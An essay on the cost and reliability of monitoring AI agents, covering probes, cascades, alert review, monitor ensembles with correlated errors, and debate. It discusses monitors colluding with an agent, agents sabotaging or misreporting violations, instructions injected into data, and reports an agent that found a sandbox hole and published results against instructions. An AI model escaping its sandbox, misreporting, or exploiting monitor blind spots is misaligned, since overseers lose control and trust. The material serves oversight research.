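Using the strongest model as the monitor, as OpenAI did in March, avoids the gap in ability, but if the agent has hidden goals, a monitor built on the same model may share them and deliberately not report the agent. OpenAI's staff accept that this risk needs watching. They said that several monitors, including older models, check each session, and that the most common misbehaviour is an excessive drive to complete the task, which a copy of the model has no obvious reason to conceal. Switching entirely to older models might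 not save money, because newer ones are often cheaper per token. Small models may not be independent either, since developers often train them on the output of larger ones.

### When less information helps

Giving a monitor more information can make it worse at detecting sabotage. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* tested monitors in three settings where agents tried to carry out sabotage without being noticed. Monitors often did better when they saw less of the agent's reasoning and actions. The paper proposes a method called extract-and-evaluate, in which one monitor picks out the relevant excerpts from a transcript and another scores only those. On a set of coding tasks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor, this method's detection rate was 16.8 percentage points higher than that of the next-best method. In the other settings, it did better than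 the alternatives or about as well.

This seems to conflict with Guan and colleagues' finding that monitors generally do best when they see everything. The strength of the monitor may explain the difference. Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking with a large reasoning budget, while GPT-4.1-mini is a much weaker model and may miss important details in a long transcript. Filtering also helped more with longer reasoning traces, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the agent's own account of its actions may mislead the monitor. Guan and colleagues saw a few cases in training where text in an agent's final response fooled their monitors.

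Filtering can also save money. At September 2026 input prices, reading a transcript of 100,000 tokens with GPT-6 Astra would cost $1. GPT-6 Luna could read it for 1 cent and pass on 3,000 tokens of excerpts, which Astra could read for 3 cents, for a total of 4 cents. These figures exclude the cost of the models' output. The method depends on Luna choosing the right excerpts, because Astra would miss any sabotage in a passage that Luna left out as routine.

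### Checks that reuse the agent's own computation

Much of the cost of monitoring comes from having a second model process text that the first has already processed. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, are separate models that block attempts to get dangerous information out of a chatbot. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples based on written rules about what to allow. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way added about 25% to the cost of inference.

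Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested ways to reuse the main model's computation. One was a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a score. Another was retraining only the model's last layer as a classifier and sharing all the earlier layers. They trained each version on about 70,000 prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons, and tested it on prompts it had not seen.

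| Check | Added compute | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Large separate classifier | 25% | Strong |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Slightly better than the 25% classifier |
| Medium separate classifier | 9% | Better than the probe |
| Small separate classifier | 2% | Slightly worse than the probe |
| Linear probe, averaged over recent tokens | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |

The estimates of how much computation the probe and the retrained layer need are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. The order of magnitude is probably right, since a probe adds almost no computation. It is less certain how well these checks would withstand attack, because the test prompts included real attempts to break other classifiers but no attacks designed against these.

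*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of reuse. After each of Claude's responses, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude replies with the type of any harm, a priority score for human review, whether it refused the request, and a one-sentence explanation. The assessment costs little because the conversation is already in the model's cache. At Claude Fable 5.1's list prices, reading 100,000 tokens costs 2.5 cents from the cache and $1 without it.

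Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show how often both were wrong. Anthropic says the method has found large-scale misuse that its other methods missed, which suggests it does more than duplicate their results at lower cost. The method is designed to catch harmful requests from users. Relying on it to catch misbehaviour by the model would be riskier, because the model would be reporting on itself.

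### Reading an agent's internal state

Probes can also check whether an agent is about to do something it isn't allowed to do. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested this on four open-weight models with simulated tools. They built each task in two versions that differed in a single fact, such as whether a policy allowed the agent to export some data. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the two versions using the model's internal activity after the agent had finished reasoning but before it wrote its command. Because the action was the same in both versions, the probe had to detect whether the agent believed it was authorised.

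The alarm threshold was set to flag 10% of authorised sensitive actions in the development data. On new tasks, the readout flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of authorised sensitive actions. It used about a hundred-millionth of the compute the agent used for that turn. A monitor that read the chain of thought used 4 to 64 times as much compute as the agent's whole turn. That ratio was high partly because the agents were small, while the monitor used about the same amount of compute whichever agent it watched.

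The readout was much cheaper to run than the chain-of-thought monitor but no more accurate overall. Once the agent had written out its plan, the monitor did about as well or slightly better. But when the researchers told agents to keep any mention of permissions out of their reasoning, the readout was better at predicting whether an agent would go on to misreport a violation. It scored 0.81 against the monitor's 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

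Fayyazi and colleagues also used the readout to intervene. On the first alarm in a session, their system adjusted the model's internal activity and had it write the action again. On later alarms, it asked an approver before the action ran. With Google's Gemma-4, the share of sessions with a violation fell from 70% to 9%, and the agent still completed its authorised work. With OpenAI's gpt-oss, the share fell only from 78% to 60%.

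On Gemma-4, 70% of the violations that the system prevented at one step happened later in the session anyway, so an effective system has to check every action. This takes much less compute with a readout than with a second model.

The readout depends on what the agent believes. In a separate test, attackers hid instructions in the data that agents read, and signed them in the user's name. The agents took the instructions as genuine, so the readout gave no warning until the researchers recalibrated it on 29 examples. The researchers did not test the readout on agents trained to hide their intentions from it. The readout also needs access to the model's internal activity, so a customer who uses a closed model through an API cannot build one.

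### Cascades and selective spending

The usual way to use such cheap checks is as the first stage of a cascade. If the first stage costs c₁ per case, the second costs c₂, and the first sends on a fraction f of all cases, the average cost is:

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

If a probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model and sends 5% of cases to a second stage that costs as much as the main model, monitoring costs 0.1% + 5% × 100% = 5.1% as much as the main model. Running the second stage on everything would cost 100%. Cunningham and colleagues found that cascades of this kind cut costs more than tenfold with little loss in performance. Some did slightly better than the expensive classifier alone, because the first stage filtered out harmless cases that the second would have flagged.

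A cascade catches only the bad cases that every stage catches. If the first stage sends 95% of bad cases to the second, and the second recognises 90% of those, the system catches about 86%. An attacker has to fool only one stage, and the first is usually the weakest. Cunningham and colleagues warn that good results on a fixed set of examples may therefore not carry over to real attacks. The first stage should send on many cases that turn out to be harmless, which is easier to afford when inference is cheaper. If the second stage's price per case falls tenfold, the same budget covers ten times as many cases.

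The same reasoning applies to very expensive checks on a small number of actions. Spending 100 times the normal cost on 0.1% of actions adds about 10% to the total bill. That could pay for repeated investigation by the best available model, or for a specially vetted agent to carry out the action. Spending that much on 1% of actions would double the bill. Spending it on every action would multiply the bill by about 100, and a company that did so would struggle to compete.

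The difficulty is choosing the right 0.1%. Some cases are fairly obvious, such as changes to a company's main database or to the code that trains the next model. Companies can also limit which agents may take dangerous actions, as they limit access to bank accounts, so that few agents need close attention. But a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look acceptable, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. In response, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole session. When the company replayed earlier incidents, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. However, the test covered only a small set of incidents, and a replayed model does not always repeat what it did the first time.

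### What alerts cost

If a company has 10 million transcripts a day and monitoring costs an assumed 4 cents per transcript, inference would cost $400,000 a day. At September 2026 input prices, 4 cents would pay for reading 400,000 tokens with GPT-6 Luna, 20,000 with GPT-6 Sol or 4,000 with GPT-6 Astra. Even if the models are cheap, someone may have to look at what they flag.

With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 833 hours, a full day's work for more than a hundred people. At $100 an hour, that costs about $83,000. Inference still costs more than that, but if its price fell 13-fold, it would cost about $31,000 a day, less than the reviewers.

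The two costs would be equal if the price of inference fell 4.8-fold. That would take about seven months if the price fell 13-fold a year, almost a year at 5-fold, and three years at 40%. If the false alarm rate rose to 1%, review would cost $833,000 a day, twice as much as inference at current prices.

Five minutes is also an optimistic estimate, because a transcript of 100,000 tokens contains about 75,000 words and would take around five hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 10,000 of these in full each day would cost $5 million. A reviewer with five minutes has to rely on the monitor to point out the suspicious part, so is unlikely to notice anything it missed.

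Most of the alerts would be false. If one transcript in 100,000 is bad, there would be 100 bad ones a day. A monitor that catches 80% of them would raise 80 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so reviewers would find a real problem in about one in 126 alerts.

More inference can reduce this workload. A human review costs $8.33 in this example, so a second check that costs $1 per alert pays for itself if it clears more than 12% of them. Suppose the check removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases. It would cost about $10,000 a day and leave 572 alerts, which people could review for less than $5,000. The system would catch 72 bad transcripts a day instead of 80. The company could use some of the savings to make the first monitor more sensitive, which might catch those eight cases and others.

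All this depends on the second model being right where the first was wrong, which is less likely if both make the same mistakes. Guan and colleagues report that, in their experience at OpenAI, false alarms have not been a major bottleneck for monitors that look for deception in internal coding traffic. But most companies have fewer staff than OpenAI who can recognise such cases.

### Checks that must finish before an action runs

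Most large-scale monitoring happens after the agent has acted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring of the company's internal AI use from interventions that can block an action, such as sandboxes, blocking classifiers and reviews of code changes.

Blocking checks make the agent wait. In Fayyazi and colleagues' experiment, the chain-of-thought monitor took 33 seconds per call, so an agent that takes 200 actions would wait an extra hour and 50 minutes. The internal readout took between 32 and 97 milliseconds, or less than 20 seconds over the session. If the readout sent 2% of actions to the slower monitor, the total delay would be about two and a half minutes.

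A smaller model or faster hardware would shorten these waits, but cheaper tokens alone would not. Probes add almost no delay because they can score the model's output while the model is still writing it. A separate classifier has to wait at least briefly for the text.

Stopping an agent after an alert is now fairly quick. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company's August rules allow up to an hour to reach that decision.

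OpenAI's long-running model shows how much an agent can do in that time. In one test, its task was to improve the training of a small language model and post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the task also came with other instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, found one and published its results on GitHub.

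To prevent incidents like this, OpenAI gave its new monitor the power to pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt less often. Pausing only for actions that are hard to undo would reduce the delay further, but it isn't always obvious which actions those are. For example, OpenAI quickly closed the model's GitHub submission, but other people had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries built on it.

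## Do many monitors catch more than one?

Once a monitor is cheap to run, a company can run several on the same transcript, as OpenAI does with its coding agents. The company then needs a rule for combining their scores into one verdict. It can average the scores and raise an alert if the average reaches a threshold, or it can raise an alert if a majority of the monitors flag the transcript. The most cautious rule is to raise an alert if even one monitor flags it.

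Two transcripts from *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety company Apollo Research, show how these rules differ. Models scored each transcript from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic). In one, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full data pipeline on production systems. The reference score was 8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave it 6, 5 and 7, respectively. In the other, an agent saved a website token to a configuration file, after correctly noting that tokens of this type are public by design. The reference score was 2, and the same models, in the same order, gave it 1, 3 and 7.

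With an alert threshold of 7, the any-flag rule catches the first case but raises a false alarm on the second. The average (6 in the first case and 3.7 in the second) and the vote miss the first case. With a threshold of 5, the average and the vote get both cases right, while the any-flag rule still raises the false alarm.

### If monitors made independent mistakes

Suppose k monitors each have a miss rate of m and a false alarm rate of f, and their mistakes are independent. Under the any-flag rule, the ensemble misses a bad case only if every monitor misses it, and it leaves a harmless case alone only if every monitor does:

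miss rate = mᵏ

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

The table compares this rule with a majority vote for monitors that each miss 20% of bad cases and flag 1% of harmless ones.

| Monitors | Misses, any flag | False alarms, any flag | Misses, majority | False alarms, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.0% | 10.4% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 0.001% |

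Ten such monitors under the any-flag rule would miss about one bad case in ten million, but they would flag about 9.6% of harmless cases. To keep the combined false alarm rate at 1%, each monitor could flag only about 0.1% of harmless cases, and making a monitor flag fewer cases usually makes it miss more bad ones.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off by having 22 models judge 1,505 pairs of responses. Each pair contained one case of misbehaviour and one harmless response to the same task. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.54), and a few models, such as GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, did fairly well on both. Choosing a better monitor can therefore reduce both kinds of error, while making the same monitor more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms.

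Changing the prompt had a similar effect. When the researchers required monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms. The requirement helped little with sycophancy and bias, where a hint or a user's opinion had swayed the answer, and monitors missed many of those cases under either prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the evidence for such misbehaviour is often spread through the text rather than contained in one passage.

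A fair test of the any-flag rule therefore compares several monitors with a single monitor made sensitive enough to raise the same number of false alarms. If the monitors' mistakes were independent, several monitors would easily catch more. But if most monitors make mistakes on the same cases, the formulas above greatly overestimate the benefit of adding monitors.

### When monitors miss the same cases

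Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact probability that two checkers both accept the same false claim. Applied to two monitors with miss rates m₁ and m₂, whose misses have correlation r, the formula is:

both miss = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

If each monitor misses 20% of bad cases and the misses are independent, 4% of bad cases get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both, so the second monitor reduces misses by only half as much as it would if they were independent. With a correlation of 1, the second monitor adds nothing. Correlated false alarms have a small advantage, because two monitors that flag the same harmless cases flag fewer harmless cases in total than two that flag different ones.

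The correlation between pairs of monitors is not enough to predict how well a larger ensemble will do. Suppose that no monitor can detect 10% of bad cases, and that each monitor independently misses a ninth of the rest. One monitor then misses 20% of all bad cases, two miss 11.1%, three miss 10.1% and ten miss 10.0%. The correlation between any two monitors' misses is about 0.44. Ten monitors catch almost no more bad cases than three, but the false alarm rate rises from 3% to 9.6% if each monitor has an independent 1% false alarm rate.

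There is some evidence that models share blind spots. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model was right on every question when the format was multiple choice, but all of them failed on 10 when they had to write their own answers. Looking for an unknown problem in a long transcript seems closer to writing an answer than to choosing one, though Chen did not test monitoring.

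### What averaging can remove

For monitors that give scores, it helps to think of each monitor's error as one part that all the monitors share and another part that is its own. Averaging shrinks only the second part. If each error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation r, the average of k scores has an error variance of:

s² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

As k grows, the second term disappears and the variance approaches r × s². Apollo Research found a correlation of 0.76 between the errors of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At that correlation, two monitors leave 88% of the original variance, ten leave 78%, and no number of monitors can remove more than 24%. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so removing 24% of the variance makes the typical error only about 13% smaller.

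Averaging monitors' scores does not remove a bias that runs in the same direction across all of them. For the production pipeline case, the seven model scores Apollo lists are all below the reference score of 8, and their average is 5.6.

The same formula can express an ensemble's size as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This number can't exceed 1/r, however large k becomes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used it to assess nine models from seven families that judged how one sentence relates to another. Each item had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no panel with that correlation could exceed 2.6. The first five judges provided 90% of what all nine did.

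The panel was right on 72% of items, while independent judges of the same quality would be expected to be right on about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Rewording the prompt or making the models' output more random changed almost nothing, and asking the judges to reason first made their errors slightly more correlated. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when they used the correct answers to set the weights.

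Other measurements fall in a similar range. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured agreement among 13 judges of chatbot answers and found that adding judges beyond about three helped little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The table applies the formula to each of them.

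| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *RoPoLL* | 13 | 0.49 to 0.71 | 1.9 to 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

People's errors seem to be less alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, and Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same items were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. None of these tasks involves monitoring agents, where the correlations could be higher or lower.

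### Apollo Research's comparison of monitors

In a study published in July 2026, Apollo Research tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as monitors by having them grade 2,904 transcripts of coding agents. The transcripts came from real coding sessions into which a model had inserted one of five kinds of failure: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions, and broader safety or security problems. Each monitor received the whole transcript and a scoring guide for that kind of failure, but was not told what the specific failure was or where it occurred.

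The study used two measures. The first was the rank correlation with the reference scores, which is 1 if the monitor ranks the transcripts in the same order of severity as the reference scores do. This matters to a company that wants to find its 50 worst transcripts. The second was the average distance from the reference score, which matters if every score above a fixed level triggers a review.

The recommended monitors varied widely in price:

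| Monitor | Price per transcript |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash + GPT-5.4 Nano | $0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash + GPT-5.4 + Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro + GPT-5.5 + Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.89 |

For a company with 10,000 sessions a day, the cheapest of these would cost $400 a day and the most expensive $8,900. Adding GPT-5.4 Nano to Gemini 3 Flash raises the cost by about a tenth. Apollo found that the average grade from two cheap models often beat a single grade from an expensive one.

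Extra spending improved results less at the top of the range. Claude Sonnet 5 reached a rank correlation of 0.89 at 19 cents, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.90 at 42 cents. Adding GPT-5.5 to Opus raised the correlation to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to that pair raised it to 0.92. The average error fell from 0.85 points for the best pair to 0.82 for the best group of three.

Asking the same model again helped much less than asking a different one. Averaging repeated grades from one model reduces random variation but leaves the model's bias, while different models' biases partly cancel. For example, Claude models often recognised a violation but discounted it because the work looked local or internal, whereas GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 tended to score higher than the others. The strongest models gained little from repeated calls because their scores barely changed between calls. Small models gained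 more, but a second call to a different model was still better in almost every case.

Models from the same provider often made the same errors. The correlation between errors reached 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Sonnet 5's and Opus 4.8's rankings of the transcripts agreed more with each other (0.93) than any model's ranking agreed with the reference (at most 0.90). All of the best ensembles combined models from different providers.

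These results have several weaknesses. The reference scores also came from models, so they may share biases with the monitors. The process that produced them was more elaborate and had information about the inserted failure, and staff agreed with it in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand. But it combined several models, so its scores might favour ensembles, which average across models in a similar way. The inserted failures may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and only 45 of the 2,904 transcripts had the top severity score. Apollo Research chose the best ensembles on the same data it used to score them, so their reported advantage is an upper bound. Apollo also has a commercial interest in the subject because it is building Watcher, a monitoring product for coding agents described on its *AI Agent Monitoring* page.

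### Are models' mistakes becoming more alike?

If stronger models make more similar mistakes, ensembles will become less useful as monitors improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

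Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on many questions simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

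A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with ability. Question difficulty explained little of the rise, and the cause remains unclear.

Similarity also affects how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 others without giving them the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. One way this can happen, which Kim and colleagues observed, is that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. A monitor that resembles the agent it watches could miss errors for the same reason, so a company may want monitors that differ from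 the agent as well as from one another.

Both studies mostly used multiple-choice questions and older models, and neither shows that similarity itself causes poor oversight. Agreement can also be a sign that monitors are good. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) tested 24 open-weight monitors on short programs, some containing deliberate backdoors. Better monitors agreed more with the other monitors, mainly because they recognised the same backdoors. Weak monitors disagreed largely because they made different mistakes. An operator who chose monitors because they disagreed could therefore end up with bad ones.

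### Mixing providers or choosing the best monitor

The studies disagree about how much it helps to mix providers. Jha found no measurable gain in detection from pairing monitors from different families, although the test could not rule out a small gain. On new data, the best single monitor scored 0.733 on Jha's detection measure, and the best group of three scored 0.723. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models on true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

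This is probably partly because the models in these studies differed greatly in quality. When Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models, a simple vote on hard questions did about 10 percentage points worse, on average, than the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. But among models of similar quality, three different models beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. Apollo's best ensembles fit this pattern, since they combined models that were all strong. Those models also had large biases in different directions. Averaging can cancel such biases, and a test of yes-or-no answers may not reveal them.

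Kohli found that the best judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, but an operator needs correct labels to identify that judge. Without them, an ensemble at least protects the operator from relying on the worst monitor. In *SynthAVE*, the panel beat every individual judge despite being worth only 2.6 votes.

Measuring correlated errors normally requires ground truth too, since two monitors that agree may both be right or both be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid the need for ground truth by asking each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", where exactly one must be true. If two models accept both statements, they have made a shared error, even if nobody knows which statement is false. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could establish without human labels that at least 11%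 were. It can't detect models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

Training may not remove monitors' shared blind spots. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on 153,581 examples of misbehaviour and harmless behaviour. It became much better at spotting safety violations but worse at spotting specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how a task is set or scored. Its miss rate on specification gaming rose from 49% to 70%. If several companies trained monitors on the same kinds of easily collected examples, those monitors could all miss the same unfamiliar behaviour.

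### How many monitors are worth paying for?

The variance formula gives a simple guide to ensemble size. Averaging k equally good monitors removes this share of the error variance:

(1 − r) × (1 − 1/k)

The correlation r determines the most that averaging can remove. At any correlation, two monitors provide half of that maximum reduction, three provide two thirds, five provide 80% and ten provide 90%.

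The best ensemble size grows slowly as calls get cheaper. Chen derives a rule that makes it roughly proportional to the square root of (1 − r)/c, where r is the correlation between monitors' errors and c is the price of a call. If three monitors are worth buying today, a 13-fold fall in price would justify about ten. With a correlation of 0.4, going from three to ten would reduce the remaining error variance from 60% to 46% of a single monitor's, which makes the typical error about 12% smaller. With a correlation of 0.76, the typical error would shrink by about 3%. The rule assumes that each added monitor is as good as the first and that its errors are no more correlated with the others', which becomes difficult to arrange as the ensemble grows. Apollo's models came from three providers, so a fourth monitor would have come from a provider already in the ensemble.

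For most purposes, then, the monitors' lack of diversity becomes the main limit somewhere between three and five monitors. Up to that size, price still matters, particularly for an ensemble of the strongest models. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, Apollo's 89-cent ensemble would cost about 7 cents, close to the current price of the cheapest monitor Apollo recommends. With a 5-fold fall it would cost about 18 cents, and with a 40% fall about 53 cents.

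Beyond that size, improving the individual monitors is likely to help more than adding others. In Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), three models graded 1,094 transcripts using different prompts. When the prompt no longer required them to write out their reasoning step by step, their average error rose by 0.25 points. The models and transcripts differed from those in the ensemble study, but that effect is about eight times the gain from adding a third model to the best pair. Jha likewise found that the same small model's detection score ranged from 0.069 to 0.228 depending on the prompt.

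## What do more rounds of debate buy?

Adding monitors helps little when they share blind spots. Debate instead uses the extra model calls to produce arguments meant to help one judge reach a better verdict. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models on questions that people cannot judge unaided.

Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The developer trains both models on these decisions. After training, a model can answer without a debate, so most of the computation and judging happens during training.

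Suppose one model recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The Alaska model objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali model replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle a narrow point about passports instead of comparing everything about the two places. If each model always picks its strongest reply, this one line of argument is evidence about all the lines they could have followed.

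Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and his co-authors treat as an open empirical question.

### How one step can settle a large question

Suppose model A gives a count of the prime numbers below 2¹⁰⁰. That number has 31 digits, so nobody could check the count by testing every number below it. Model A also has to give the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and model B picks out a wrong one. Model A then splits that half, and so on. After about 100 rounds the dispute is down to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only adds and subtracts.

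Irving and colleagues express the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Let H be the judge's procedure, which returns 1 if model A wins. Model A has a winning strategy on question q if:

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Here model A makes statements x₁, x₃ and so on, and model B makes the others. Without debate, a judge whose time grows polynomially with the size of the question can decide the problems in P. If a model proposes an answer and the judge checks it, the judge can decide the problems in NP. With a polynomial number of rounds of debate, the judge can decide the problems in PSPACE, which are all those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

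The proof assumes that both models play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies H without error. Unlimited computing power is a large assumption. In the prime example, model A has to know the true count, and the best method Irving and his co-authors cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps for n-bit numbers. That is about 10¹⁵ steps for 100 bits and about 10³⁰ for 200 bits. A 13-fold fall in the price of computing would extend the range by only about seven bits.

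The judge's share of the work can be tiny. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of a debate a judge has to inspect. They treat a question as a circuit of s elementary operations. Model A writes down the result of every operation, and model B points to one that it says is wrong. The judge reads the location, the disputed result and its two inputs:

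bits inspected ≤ log₂(s) + 3

The limit is 23 bits for a million operations and 33 bits for a billion. A thousandfold increase in operations therefore adds ten bits to the judge's work, while model A has to write a thousand times as much. At $10 per million tokens and one token per operation, writing out a billion operations would cost $10,000. A 13-fold price fall would reduce that to about $770 and leave the judge's work unchanged. If debate worked this way in practice, cheap inference would be very useful for it.

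### The cost of a round

In many experiments, both models write at the same time and see only the earlier rounds. If each writes L tokens a round, the transcript contains 2L(k − 1) tokens when round k begins, and both models have to read it. Over r rounds they read:

2 × [0 + 2L + 4L + … + 2L(r − 1)] = 2Lr(r − 1) tokens

They write only 2Lr tokens. Doubling the number of rounds therefore doubles the writing but roughly quadruples the reading.

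With caching, only the 2L tokens added since a model's last turn cost the full input price. The table shows the cost of debates with 500-token statements at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices of $2 per million tokens for input, $10 for output and $0.10 for cached input.

| Rounds | Tokens written | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 6,000 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
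| 10 | 10,000 | 90,000 | $0.28 | $0.14 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 870,000 | $2.04 | $0.50 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 9,900,000 | $20.80 | $2.37 |

The amount of reading still grows with the square of the number of rounds, but caching cuts the price of rereading old text to a twentieth. Reading costs more than writing after six rounds without caching, whereas with caching, rereading old text doesn't cost more than writing until about round 100.

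These figures leave out the judge, the models' private reasoning and the material under debate. If two models debate an agent's 100,000-token transcript and each reads it in all ten rounds, they process 2 million tokens of transcript. That costs $4 without caching and about 58 cents with it, so reading the transcript costs more than the debate itself.

If prices fall 13-fold, the same budget will pay for about 3.6 times as many rounds (the square root of 13) in a long debate without caching. With caching, what a 3-round debate costs today would then pay for about 30 rounds.

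### When the cost is exponential

Much less is affordable if the models have to explore every line of argument. With b possible replies to each statement, a tree with d levels has bᵈ lines. A two-way tree with 30 levels has about a billion, while a debate that follows one path needs only 30 rounds. If prices fall by a factor F, the number of extra levels the same budget can cover is:

log F / log b

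If the price of inference falls 13-fold, the same budget pays for 3.7 more levels of a tree that branches two ways at each level, or 1.1 more levels of one that branches ten ways. A 5-fold fall pays for 2.3 more levels of the two-way tree. The 40% yearly fall that Zhu estimates would add less than one level a year to that tree.

In the project described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the judge evaluated a whole conversation, without an explicit tree of arguments, rather than a single path to one disputed point. The researchers expected this to be less brittle, but to make some questions "extremely expensive to resolve" and others perhaps impossible.

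Following one path also works only if the honest model can find the path that leads to the mistake. If finding it takes exponential computation, so does the debate, even if the transcript is short.

### Limiting the honest model's work

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest model needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem. For a computation of T steps, the honest model's work grows as T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Model A writes out all its reasoning, model B points to a step it disputes, and people judge only that step. In the paper's main example, a model drafts a long legal contract, and human raters read the same number of sentences however long the contract is.

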